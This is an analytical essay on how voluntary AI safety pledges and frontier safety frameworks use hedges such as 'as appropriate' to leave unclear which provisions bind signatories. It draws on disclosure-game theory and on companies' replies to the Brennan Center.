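# Unspecified partial adherence in voluntary AI safety pledges

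## What it means to follow a pledge in part without saying which part

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made public safety promises, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release, guarding them against theft and labeling AI-made images. Most of these promises are voluntary, and many are qualified with phrases such as "as appropriate", "where relevant" or "aim to". Sometimes a company says only that it supports a whole set of principles or acts in line with them. Readers then know that the company accepts some of the text but cannot tell which parts.

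Unspecified partial adherence is a company's claim to follow a set of principles in part, or subject to a general qualifier, without naming the provisions that bind it. A provision is one separately stated commitment, measure or recommendation. A general qualifier is a phrase such as "where applicable" that limits a commitment but leaves open when the limit applies. If the company names the provisions it does not accept, its partial adherence is specified.

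### Pledges, frameworks and codes

A voluntary pledge is a public commitment that several companies sign without being legally required to. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, describes companies that revise their commitments unilaterally and have no forum where they must justify a safety decision. Each company therefore decides for itself what a qualifier such as "appropriate" requires, whereas a judge could settle a dispute over the same word in a contract.

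A frontier safety framework is a developer's own document about how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable ("frontier") models. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI a Preparedness Framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of these documents, under which the developer must add further safeguards if a model reaches a threshold (a stated level of capability or risk). Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison kept up to date by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

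A code of practice is a detailed voluntary text that a regulator accepts as a way of showing compliance with a law. The main example is the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can sign the code to demonstrate that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties apply whether or not a developer signs.

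The main AI texts came in this order:

- **21 July 2023.** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to a set of commitments with the Biden administration; the companies are listed in ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). The eight commitments themselves are in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).
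- **September 2023.** Eight more companies joined on 12 September, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The first frontier safety framework appeared the same month.
- **30 October 2023.** The G7 governments issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, eleven actions that any organisation may endorse.
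- **16 February 2024.** Technology companies announced the AI Elections Accord, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), at the Munich Security Conference.
- **21 May 2024.** Sixteen companies made commitments at a summit in Seoul, including a promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The policy archive AGORA holds a copy of the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
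- **25 September 2024.** The first signatories of the EU's AI Pact promised to start applying parts of the AI Act early, as announced in the European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024).
- **2025.** The EU published its code of practice, and California passed a law that makes large developers publish a framework. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.
- **19 February 2026.** Companies made commitments in New Delhi on sharing data about AI use and on testing models in more languages, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). Catastrophic risk was not the subject.
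- **September 2026.** Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks, counting files that a company had replaced without a new version number.

So wording that companies first chose for voluntary documents now sits in texts that regulators read.

### One pledge, five companies

Imagine a pledge with five provisions. Each signatory will:

1. have outside experts test every new model before release;
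2. publish the test results within 30 days of release;
3. let no more than fifty employees copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work;
4. report any serious incident to the government within 72 hours;
5. hold back any model that crosses a stated danger threshold until safeguards are in place.

Five invented companies respond to the pledge. Alder and Elm sign without exceptions, which is full adherence. Birch signs everything except provision 4 and says so, which is specified partial adherence. Cedar announces that it "follows the pledge where applicable". Dogwood refuses to sign.

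Some months later each of them has a serious incident. Alder reports it the next day and the other four tell nobody.

Elm is in breach because it did not meet the requirements of a provision that bound it. Breach concerns conduct, while the other four cases concern what a company has announced. Dogwood has broken no promise, and its safety practice could be the best of the five. Birch has broken no promise either, and it gave fair warning to anyone who cared about incident reports. No one can tell whether Cedar has broken a promise, because it can say that provision 4 did not apply to a company of its kind, or to this incident, without contradicting its announcement.

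A pledge with five provisions has 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of binding provisions, from none to all. Alder, Birch and Dogwood have each specified exactly one set, while Cedar's statement, read as "some but not all", fits 30. With eight provisions, as in the White House text, it would fit 254. To prove that Cedar follows no part of the pledge, a critic would have to show failure on all five provisions, whereas one failure is enough to prove that Elm is in breach.

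(The count treats each provision as a single unit, and real texts are messier. Zhu counts a sentence as a commitment if the company is its subject and it either contains a verb of commitment or describes a standing practice. By that rule the first version of Anthropic's framework alone holds 73.)

Real companies have taken Birch's position. For example, The Standard reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* that xAI had announced it would sign one of the three chapters of the EU code. Criticizing a code does not by itself make a company's adherence partial. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google worried that the code might slow AI development in Europe, but still signed it.

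Outsiders can check whether companies have kept some of the Seoul commitments, but not others. The promise to publish a framework had a deadline and no qualifier, so METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, could list the signatories that had not yet produced one, among them Inflection AI, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The same companies also promised to assess risks before deployment "and, as appropriate, before and during training". Even if outsiders learned that one of them had assessed no risks during training, they could not tell whether it had broken this promise.

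### Four ways to leave the binding part open

Cedar qualified the whole text at once. Phrases such as "in spirit", "aligned with" and "where applicable" do this when a company attaches them to a pledge as a whole, leaving it unclear which provisions bind. A company can have an honest reason for such a qualifier. The Munich Security Conference explained that the election commitments apply "where they are relevant for services each company provides", and a company that runs no social network has nothing to detect on one. But clear cases like this would also be the easiest to write down. A short list of the relevant provisions for each signatory would have turned the qualifier into specified partial adherence.

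A company can also attach the qualifier to a single provision, as in "report any serious incident, as appropriate, within 72 hours". The reader then knows that the pledge covers incident reporting but not when a report is due. This is a smaller gap, unless the qualifier applies to the provision that would be hardest to keep. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks use "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing the developer's most consequential steps, such as halting development.

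A pledge can also be vague about its scope, which is harder to notice. Suppose provision 1 covers "every new frontier model" and the pledge doesn't define one. The duty to test is then firm, but it is unclear which models it covers. A weak definition has much the same effect. The Seoul text defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", but it gives no measure of capability and names nobody to apply one. A developer whose model is slightly behind the leading ones could argue that it is covered or that it isn't. Some limits on scope are not hedges. The signatories in Munich explicitly excluded models meant for research or primarily for business customers, so a reader can tell what the pledge leaves out.

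The last device is a verb that promises only effort. If a company "aims to" report incidents, it is hard to prove that it didn't try. Zhu ranks the verbs in four tiers, from strongest to weakest: "must", "will", "commit to" and plain statements of practice; "intend", "aim" and "expect"; "may", "could" and "consider"; and "recommend" and "encourage". A forum post from May 2024, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, observed that OpenAI and Anthropic committed to regular risk assessment while Google "aims" for it. Ranking verbs misses some weak promises, because a firm verb can be followed by a promise only to try. In the pledge text from the EU AI Office (2024), organisations that join the AI Pact "agree to make best efforts" to meet its core commitments. They may also choose among the other commitments, and they consent to the Office publishing their choices. A signatory can therefore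 specify exactly which provisions it accepts and still promise no result under any of them.

The devices combine easily. "Cedar aims to report serious incidents involving frontier models, as appropriate" contains three of them in eleven words.

The definition includes undefined scopes and effort verbs because, like general qualifiers, they leave the reader unable to write down what the company must do. A narrower definition might exclude them, since they are not strictly general qualifiers.

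### Hedged provisions and imprecise ones

A hedged provision differs from one that is merely imprecise. If provision 4 read "report any serious incident promptly", Elm and a critic could argue about whether nine days is prompt, but they would agree that Elm had to report. With a hedged provision, they would first have to settle whether Elm owed anything at all. A time limit would fix "promptly", but fixing "as appropriate" requires a stated condition or a named exception.

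The word "appropriate" can make a pledge vague about either the standard a company must meet or when the duty applies. Under the White House commitments of July 2023, companies store model weights in "an appropriately secure environment". The duty to store them securely always applies, and only the standard is vague. The same companies will engage with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate", which leaves unclear when they must engage.

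Imprecision is common in the frameworks as well. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and noted that thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. When wording is this imprecise, the two faults are harder to tell apart. If a framework requires a pause only when risk is "severe", and the developer alone judges severity, the provision is formally binding but leaves the developer about as much freedom as "as appropriate" would.

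### How often the phrases occur

The phrase "in spirit", a handy label for loose endorsement, is hard to find in the texts companies sign. The counts below come from a word search of six joint texts, including the revised commitments for the second White House round in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).

| Text | "as appropriate" | "where appropriate" | "where applicable" | "in spirit" |
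|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White House, September 2023 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G7 code, October 2023 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| AI Elections Accord, February 2024 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul commitments (AGORA copy), May 2024 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI Pact (EU AI Office), September 2024 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"As appropriate" occurs 18 times and "where appropriate" nine times. Seven of the 18 are in the G7 code, with one each in actions 1, 5 and 7 and two each in actions 3 and 4. "Where applicable" does not occur, but the G7 code uses "when and as applicable" once, in a sentence about which stages of a system's life the actions cover. These counts are crude because they leave out similar phrases, such as "where relevant" and "to the extent feasible", and treat a qualifier on a minor consultation the same as one on safety testing.

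Signed pledges mostly hedge one provision at a time. Qualifiers that apply to a whole pledge are rare, and they appear mostly in what companies say about it afterwards. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, Inflection AI wrote that it and other companies "support" the code. In correspondence released by the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, Amazon said that it continued to invest in AI safety "in line with" the voluntary commitments it had joined. Neither phrase commits the company to a particular provision.

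## What theory says an unspecified pledge tells its reader

A claim to follow an eight-provision pledge "in part", like Cedar's announcement, leaves open 254 of the 256 possible sets of accepted provisions, while a full list of the accepted provisions leaves one.

Suppose the reader began by thinking all 256 sets equally likely. A full list would then provide eight bits of information, equivalent to the answers to eight yes-or-no questions, while "in part" would provide about a hundredth of a bit. Any single provision belongs to 128 of the 256 sets before the announcement and 127 of the remaining 254 afterwards, so the odds that the company accepted it stay even. Someone who cares mainly about incident reports has therefore learned nothing about them. Real readers don't start from even odds, because they know that companies accept undemanding provisions more readily than demanding ones, but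 they knew that before the announcement too. Even an incomplete list helps a lot. If a company says whether it accepts each of three provisions, only 31 or 32 sets remain.

The same arithmetic shows why it is hard to catch such a company breaking its word. A company keeps its promise if it observes every provision it promised to observe. Eight provisions, each either observed or not, allow 256 patterns of conduct. A company that accepted all eight keeps its promise under only one of them. A company that listed six keeps it under four, since it may do as it likes about the other two. A pledge to comply "in part" is consistent with 255 patterns, all except observing none of the provisions, and "where applicable" is consistent with all 256, because the company can say that nothing applied.

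No conduct could contradict or confirm that last announcement, so a company that quietly observes all eight provisions gets no credit for keeping a promise. Critics can still attack what a company does on its merits or argue that it never meant what it said, but they can't accuse it of breaking a commitment.

### Why silence ought to unravel

Two economists argued in 1981 that vague claims of this kind should not last. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of boxed apples who may say as little as he likes but may not lie. A box holds up to 100 apples. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. Buyers assume the lowest number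 that fits what the seller says, so he does best to state the true number.

In the general version of the model, the seller names any set of possible qualities that includes the true one. A seller that names every possible quality reveals nothing, and a company that says "in part" comes very close to that, because it names 254 of 256 possibilities.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman whose report may be "very vague" but never false. The proof is by contradiction. If a good seller and a bad one made the same vague statement, buyers would pay a price between the values of the two products, and the good seller could earn more by being exact. He would therefore stop being vague, and the same argument then applies to the best of the remaining vague sellers.

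Suppose four firms follow 8, 6, 4 and 2 of a pledge's 8 provisions. Readers know these numbers but not which firm each belongs to, and every firm wants readers to think it follows as many provisions as possible. Each firm can either publish a truthful list of the provisions it follows or say only that it supports the pledge.

| Firms still silent | Provisions readers credit to each | What the best silent firm gets by listing for free | What it gets if listing costs 2.5 |
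|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, 4, 2 | 5 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 4, 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |

If all four firms are silent, readers judge each to follow the average of five provisions. The firm that follows eight gains by listing them. Readers then judge the other three at their average of four, so the firm that follows six lists its provisions too, and then the firm that follows four does the same. Readers now know that the last firm follows two, whether or not it says so.

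Now suppose that publishing a list lowers a firm's payoff by 2.5, perhaps because a future plaintiff could quote it. The firm with eight still lists, because it gets 5.5 by listing and 5 by staying silent. The firm with six would get 3.5 by listing and gets 4 by staying silent, so it stays silent along with the firms with four and two, and unraveling stops after one step.

Disclosure could also have stopped after two firms. If readers already expect the firm with six to publish, they credit the silent firms with only 3, so that firm does better by publishing, which leaves it with 3.5. Both outcomes are stable at the same cost, and which one occurs depends on what readers expect. In this example, the three best firms always publish if the cost is below 1, and all four can stay silent only if it is at least 3.

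Assuming a flat deduction for disclosure may be too generous, because legal exposure could grow with the length of the list. At half a point per provision, the firm with eight provisions would lose 4 points and be left with 4, which is less than the 5 it gets by saying nothing. The most careful company in the industry would then have a reason to be vague. This limits the skeptical rule that readers should assume the worst. Assuming the worst would be correct for only one of the three silent firms in the table.

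### Lists that nobody can check

Cost can stop unraveling, but a more serious problem for AI pledges is that outsiders often can't check a list. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world. Patients can't verify the claim, partly because "best" is too vague. A company's statement that it restricts access to its model weights is precise enough, but an outsider would need inside access to confirm it.

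Grossman's remedy for quality that buyers can't check is a warranty on something they can observe. A lawyer who can't prove her skill can agree to charge much less if she loses. An AI company could promise a payment for every serious incident. That would work better for common failures than for catastrophic ones, because years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the company was careful.

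Readers must also notice when something is missing. Milgrom's result assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also showed that if the buyer can take in only k facts, the seller reports the k most favorable ones. A busy reader who will remember three provisions should therefore expect to hear about the company's best three, whether it follows three or all eight.

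Unraveling also requires that readers know the sender is informed and that they agree on what counts as better. The apple buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but a company may never have worked out which provisions it accepts, in which case it isn't hiding anything by being vague. The buyers also agree that more apples are better. Readers of a pledge may disagree about whether outside testing matters more than security, and then there is no single worst reading for them to assume. Bertomeu, whose model allows for both reporting costs and gaps in what the sender knows, links unraveling to the breakdown of a "lemons" market, in which owners of good used cars withdraw because buyers offer only an average price. The firm with eight provisions is much like the owner of a good car, except that it can leave the pool by publishing a list.

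Economists call a claim cheap talk when nobody can check it and making it carries no direct penalty or expense. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the sender then reveals only which range the truth falls in. Suppose a company's adherence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Readers want their trust to match it, and the company wants 10 points more trust than it deserves. Exact figures would be useless because companies would inflate them. Two messages can still be informative, "strong" from companies above 30 and "weak" from those below. Readers respond with trust of 65 and 15, the midpoints of the two ranges. A company at exactly 30 would like trust of 40, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no reason to prefer one message. Companies above 30 do best by saying "strong", and those below do best by saying "weak".

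If the company wants b extra points, the line falls at 50 − 2b. At b = 25 it reaches zero, and the messages carry no information. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything if it shares the receiver's interests and nothing if their interests are directly opposed. AI companies and their readers both want to avoid disasters, so their interests aren't directly opposed. But a company probably also wants to look safe no matter how safe it is, which raises b.

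*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) connects the two theories with a model in which senders can lie but have some reason not to. They may face occasional audits, find it hard to falsify records, or simply dislike lying. Senders in the model nearly always exaggerate, and receivers discount what they hear, so a sender who told the exact truth would seem worse than he is. This could deter a company from being the first to admit that it follows five of eight provisions while its competitors all declare their support.

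It also suggests that a list of the parts followed is useful even when outsiders can check it only occasionally, because a false list is a lie that one leaked document or incident could expose. "We follow it in part" is almost never a lie, so even a heavy penalty for lying would rarely apply to it.

### Vagueness that both sides want

People with good lawyers also choose vagueness openly, so it need not be a sign of concealment. Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, studied takeovers in which the buyer may walk away after a "material adverse change" in the target's business. The parties could replace that phrase with a figure for earnings or share price, but they rarely do, despite calls for precision after the September 2001 attacks and the 2008 credit crisis.

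Some of the reasons also apply to AI pledges. Vague terms take less work to draft. Each side can interpret them as it prefers, which helps to get an agreement signed. And whoever asks for a precise definition may seem to expect a dispute over it. A company that asked the other signatories to define "as appropriate" might look like the one planning to rely on it, so all of them could keep quiet even if most would have welcomed a definition.

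A share price is easy to check, but it can fall for reasons unrelated to the target's condition. Choi and Triantis are more interested in another benefit of the word "material", which is that disputes over it are expensive to take to court, and the expense discourages bad claims. Suppose the seller would gain 10 by forcing the sale through, a lawsuit costs 4, and the court is right 70% of the time. If there was no material change, suing brings the seller 7 on average, for a net gain of 3. If there was one, suing brings 3, for a net loss of 1. The seller therefore sues only when it is in the right, whereas it would sue every time if suing were free.

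The mechanism that makes vague contract terms useful later requires a court whose judgments are at least roughly accurate and a party that must pay before it learns the result. A voluntary pledge normally has neither, so its signatories get the advantages of vagueness when they sign but not the later benefit.

Thomas (2023), in *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, begins by advising drafters to be vague if a vague term would bring them a strategic advantage. This advice serves the drafter's interests, so a reader on the other side has reason to be wary of vague terms. Thomas also recommends vague wording when a precise rule would be easy to get around, with precise illustrations added if other considerations favor precision. An AI company could likewise keep "as appropriate" in its pledge and give three cases in which it would count a report as appropriate.

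### Being bound and being precise

Calling a rule "vague" can mean that it is not binding or that it is imprecise. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes obligation, meaning that a rule binds an actor; precision, meaning that it defines the required conduct unambiguously; and delegation, meaning that a third party has authority to interpret and apply it. Each can be high or low independently of the others. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an accord on security in Europe, was moderately precise but explicitly not binding. American antitrust law is binding but imprecise, though courts have interpreted it for more than a century.

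A typical voluntary AI pledge is low on both legal obligation and delegation. A company that lists the provisions it accepts is still not legally bound, but readers know what it has promised. Without that list, they can't tell even what it is morally obliged to do. The qualifiers in AI pledges have counterparts in treaties. Abbott and colleagues describe contingent obligations, which apply only after a state has considered its own circumstances, and hortatory ones, such as to "endeavor" to do something. "As appropriate" often works like a contingent obligation, and "aims to" is hortatory.

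A rule's wording matters more without delegation. When no outside body has the authority to interpret the rule, the actors it is supposed to restrain usually interpret it themselves. Abbott and colleagues add that some treaty provisions are so general that nobody can meaningfully assess compliance. They think this imprecision is usually deliberate rather than a result of bad drafting, and they don't think more legalization is always better.

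### When policy and practice come apart

Even a perfectly specific list describes only a policy, and an organization's daily work can differ from its formal policies. Sociologists call this gap decoupling, an idea that dates back to Meyer and Rowan in 1977. An organization adopts the rules that outsiders expect, and its staff carry on much as before.

Decoupling is a gap between a company's policy and its practice, so an auditor needs to know the policy to measure it. If a company lists incident reporting among the provisions it accepts and nobody inside reports incidents, the auditor can easily describe the failure. But if the company only "supports" the pledge, the auditor must first decide what its policy was. Unspecified adherence therefore makes decoupling harder to detect, though it doesn't show that any has occurred.

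Even a list of the provisions a company accepts doesn't show whether following them achieves their purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that a gap between means and ends has become more common and matters more than the gap between policy and practice. When means and ends diverge, an organization does what its policy requires, but the activity may not serve its purpose. Where the link between them is hard to see, monitoring makes organizations more complex, keeps them in constant reform and often draws resources away from their core goals. A company could follow all eight provisions, document every one, and still use tests that miss the dangerous behavior. The paperwork might also take time away from better tests.

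Practice can also fall short of policy without bad faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that firms' practices diverged from their policies in different ways and for different reasons, even under identical pressures. Where a company's response arose locally, without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. An unplanned gap could also arise at an AI company whose policy staff sign a pledge that its engineers have never read.

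### How far the defence of open wording reaches

One good reason for open wording is that nobody knows which tests will best reveal dangerous abilities in next year's models. A pledge that names today's tests could oblige companies to keep running them after better ones exist. Lawyers distinguish a rule that settles in advance what is unacceptable, such as a speed limit, from a standard, such as "do not drive recklessly". A standard lets someone decide afterwards, with the facts available, which is useful when the facts are changing quickly.

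A firm that sells only to hospitals also faces different risks from one that runs a public chatbot, and a single detailed rule would fit at least one of them badly. Developers can game precise rules too. If a pledge required safeguards above a certain test score, a developer could aim to score just below it. A precise rule can also require less than a loose one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally drive at 50 miles an hour and take "slowly" to mean ten miles an hour less than usual. A sign saying "drive slowly" would bring them down to 40, while a limit of 55 would change nothing.

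Finally, looser terms may bring in more participants. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) finds that states, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements, with less precision, obligation or delegation. These arrangements can also become stricter later. In 1985, governments agreed a general convention on the ozone layer that mostly urged action rather than requiring it, and two years later they added the detailed Montreal Protocol. If they had insisted on the details in 1985, they might not have agreed a convention at all.

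Most of these arguments justify flexibility in how a company meets a provision much more than they justify hiding whether it accepts the provision. Even when the science is uncertain, a company can commit to testing every new model for dangerous abilities with the best methods it knows, without specifying them. Uncertainty may be an obstacle when nobody knows whether a provision makes sense at all, such as a duty to watermark text if no watermark survives editing. But the company can mark that provision as undecided and give a date for returning to it. Readers would learn far more from that than from "where applicable".

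The differences between companies are a reason for each to list the provisions it accepts. If a provision doesn't suit a hospital supplier, the supplier is best placed to say so and can note the exception in one line. The gaming argument doesn't apply here either, because it concerns thresholds, and a statement that the company accepts provision 4 contains no threshold to stay just below. A company could still game the list by accepting seven easy provisions and declining the one that would constrain it, but readers would at least see which one it had declined.

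The participation argument does apply to silence about which provisions bind. Some companies may sign only if they can avoid saying what they accept, because of legal exposure or because a short list would embarrass them. In the example of the four firms, requiring every signatory to publish a list at a cost of 2.5 might drive away the firm with four provisions and the firm with two. Their vague signatures could be worth having if signing leads them to follow more provisions over time. If they would have behaved the same anyway, their signatures only add two names to the pledge and make its more careful signatories harder to distinguish from the rest.

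A pledge could avoid some of this trade-off by letting companies sign and then specify, by a fixed date, which parts they adhere to. The Seoul signatories accepted a similar sequence when they promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit. Silence at signing would then be temporary, and readers could treat a missed deadline as a breach.

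## How joint industry pledges leave the binding provisions open

Most joint AI pledges are single texts that each company signs in full, so signatories rarely have to say which provisions they accept. The wording still leaves open what binds them, because each pledge in the table has at least one phrase that makes a duty depend on someone's judgment, nearly always that of the company that owes the duty. The New Delhi entry is based on press accounts of the announcement.

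| Pledge | Qualifier | Provision affected | Who decides when it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | "more powerful than the current industry frontier" | The five commitments about particular models | Signatory |
| White House, July and September 2023 | "as appropriate" | Engaging with governments, civil society and academia | Signatory |
| White House, September 2023 | "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" | Which dangers testing must cover | Signatory |
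| G7 code, October 2023 | "where appropriate" | Dealing with incidents and misuse after release | The organisation |
| AI Elections Accord, February 2024 | "where they are relevant for services each company provides" | The whole accord | Signatory |
| Seoul, May 2024 | "as appropriate" | Assessing risks before and during training | Signatory |
| Seoul, May 2024 | "how, if at all" | Involving outsiders in risk assessment | Signatory, which must explain its answer |
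| Seoul, May 2024 | Exception for risky or commercially sensitive details | Public transparency | Signatory |
| AI Pact, September 2024 | "best efforts" | The core commitments | Signatory |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Flexibility in tools and methods | Testing in more languages | Signatory |

### Which models the White House pledge covers

The two White House texts of 2023 use "as appropriate" in the same two places but cover different models. The July text applied its model-specific commitments only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" (it gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier). The September text instead compared models with the most advanced one the signatory itself had produced.

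Five of the eight commitments depend on this clause. They concern red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-made images and sound, and publishing reports on what a model can do.

Suppose a single score measured a model's power. The industry's best model scores 100, and a smaller company whose best model scores 60 releases one that scores 75. None of the five commitments apply to the new model under the July wording, but all five do under the September wording. Any model that beats the whole industry also beats its developer's earlier work, so the September clause covers every model the July clause does, plus those from companies that are behind but have improved on their own best. For the developer of the leading model, the two clauses cover the same models.

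All this assumes that both clauses measure from the same date, but neither specifies one. If "current" means 2023, every model released since then that is stronger than GPT-4 has been in scope, including small and cheap ones. If it means the day of release, a model that comes out a week after a stronger rival is exempt under the July wording, however dangerous it is. The July examples are "currently released" models, which favors the fixed date, but a signatory could reasonably treat them as illustrations. Nearly every new model from a large developer would now be in scope if the date is fixed at 2023, but only those stronger than every model already released would be if it is the day of release.

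The word "overall" is just as open to interpretation. A model built for biology could outperform every other model in its field and still be less powerful overall than a general chatbot. Yet biological risk is at the top of the list that red-teamers must examine.

Some of a pledge's duties may not apply to every model in its scope. Companies promise red-teaming for "major public releases" and reports for "significant" ones, so neither duty covers a model that a company uses only internally.

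### What companies owe for a model in scope

The September text widened the scope but weakened the commitment to testing. In July, companies promised to give significant attention to five kinds of danger: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the use of tools and physical systems; self-replication; and societal harms such as bias. In September they promised this only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". But developers find out what a model is capable of by testing it, so a developer that wrongly assumes its model can't help anyone build a weapon may skip the test that would reveal the mistake.

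The September text also refers twice to "contractual obligations", but it is doubtful that either reference creates a broad exception to the pledge. One qualifies what companies "understand" about red-teaming and the other what an information-sharing forum "can" do, and neither sentence contains a duty that the phrase could limit. A broad exception would let a signatory narrow its pledge by promising a customer secrecy, because companies write their own contracts.

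Both texts have other weak points. Reports need to describe tests for dangerous capabilities only as far as disclosing them is "responsible". Companies must mark content only from systems they introduce after developing a watermark, and they have no deadline for developing one.

Some of the gaps appear without any qualifying language. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023) points out that the companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could test thoroughly, find something alarming, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to test. The paper also notes that the White House announcement referred broadly to AI-generated content, while the full text covers only sound and images.

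### Qualifiers that an outsider could apply

Outsiders can check some qualifiers more easily than others. The G7 code asks developers to mark AI-made content "where technically feasible", and to deal with patterns of misuse after release "where appropriate". Feasibility is partly a question of fact. If three developers watermark their images, a fourth can hardly claim that watermarking is impossible. It is hard to think of similar evidence that would show when action against misuse was appropriate.

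The relevance test in the Munich election accord is closer to a feasibility test. Anyone can find out which services a company provides, even if they can't tell how much the company should do on those services.

### The Seoul exceptions

METR counted four companies that joined the Seoul commitments after the first sixteen. The commitments cover slightly more than the July 2023 pledge, because they include models that only equal the best existing ones.

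Apart from the clause on assessing risks before and during training, the uses of "as appropriate" in AGORA's copy of the text largely concern outsiders: whether developers consider the results of evaluations, whether home governments have a say in setting thresholds, and whether trusted parties receive details that the public does not. A developer could decide that no government needed to comment on its thresholds or see its confidential results, and it would not have contradicted any of these sentences. (Governments do get to judge one thing. The evaluators may include bodies that they "deem appropriate", but the developer still decides when to consider the results.)

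Signatories promise to explain how, if at all, governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to their own frameworks. A company that involves none of them can keep this promise by saying so, but breaks it by saying nothing. This makes "how, if at all" more useful to readers than "as appropriate," which carries no duty to report. If it did, readers would know which companies had assessed risks during training.

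The exception for sensitive information is also better than a bare "as appropriate" because it states a condition. Companies promise public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". That probably covers detailed results from a bioweapons test but not the size of the safety team. But outsiders can't check whether withheld information meets the condition, and companies don't have to disclose that they left anything out. If a company published a short note of what it withheld and why, readers would know how it had used the exception. Under the text, companies should still share the details with trusted parties as a safeguard, but only "as appropriate".

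The strongest promise in the Seoul text has no such qualifier. Signatories commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds. But they set those thresholds themselves and assess whether the remaining risk is below them. They may change their approach later if they publish the change and their reasons, a condition that neither White House text contains.

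### How signatories answered the Brennan Center

In December 2024 the Brennan Center asked signatories of the White House pledge and the Munich accord what they had done to meet their commitments, and suggested that they answer by number. Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon in general terms about red-teaming, industry partnerships and content marking. Microsoft, which had signed both pledges, sent details of its election work. Google, Inflection and Palantir addressed the White House commitments one by one.

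Answers given by number revealed more, especially Inflection's. The company had no formal watermarking system, was still "exploring ways" to have independent experts evaluate its models, and planned to publish regular reports on what its systems could do. It had accepted commitments on all three subjects eighteen months earlier.

It is hard to say whether Inflection had broken its pledge. It could have argued that the July scope clause exempted it because none of its models was ahead of the industry, or that the watermarking commitment had no deadline, but it made neither argument. It also copied the commitments from the shorter White House announcement, where the promise of testing covers "their AI systems" and is not limited to frontier models. Inflection therefore measured itself against a broader pledge than the one in the full text.

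Google's reply was much longer and contained no comparable admissions. It listed other pledges among its actions, citing its signature on the Seoul commitments under information sharing and the Munich accord under content marking. It also described the accord's signatories as managing election content on their platforms "in line with their own policies and practices", which would mean that each signatory has partly written the standard it has to meet.

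Among the accord's other signatories, Arm described its hardware for tracing where content came from, and LG AI Research described its training courses and its method of detecting AI-made images. The accord's relevance qualifier exists for companies like these, but neither listed the commitments it considered irrelevant.

Critics could quote three shortcomings that Inflection had admitted, but Amazon's general reply gave them very little to quote. This disadvantage to candid companies can stop what is called unraveling, in which companies disclose one after another so that their silence isn't taken as a bad sign. That is one reason to ask every signatory for the same list. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies disclose how they meet their commitments without being asked.

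### Signing the whole text or choosing from a list

Palantir, a software company, signed the whole White House pledge in September 2023. In its reply to the Brennan Center, it explained that most of the commitments were designed for developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models), which was not its main business. It said it had concentrated instead on "the spirit of these commitments", a phrase that does not appear in the signed texts.

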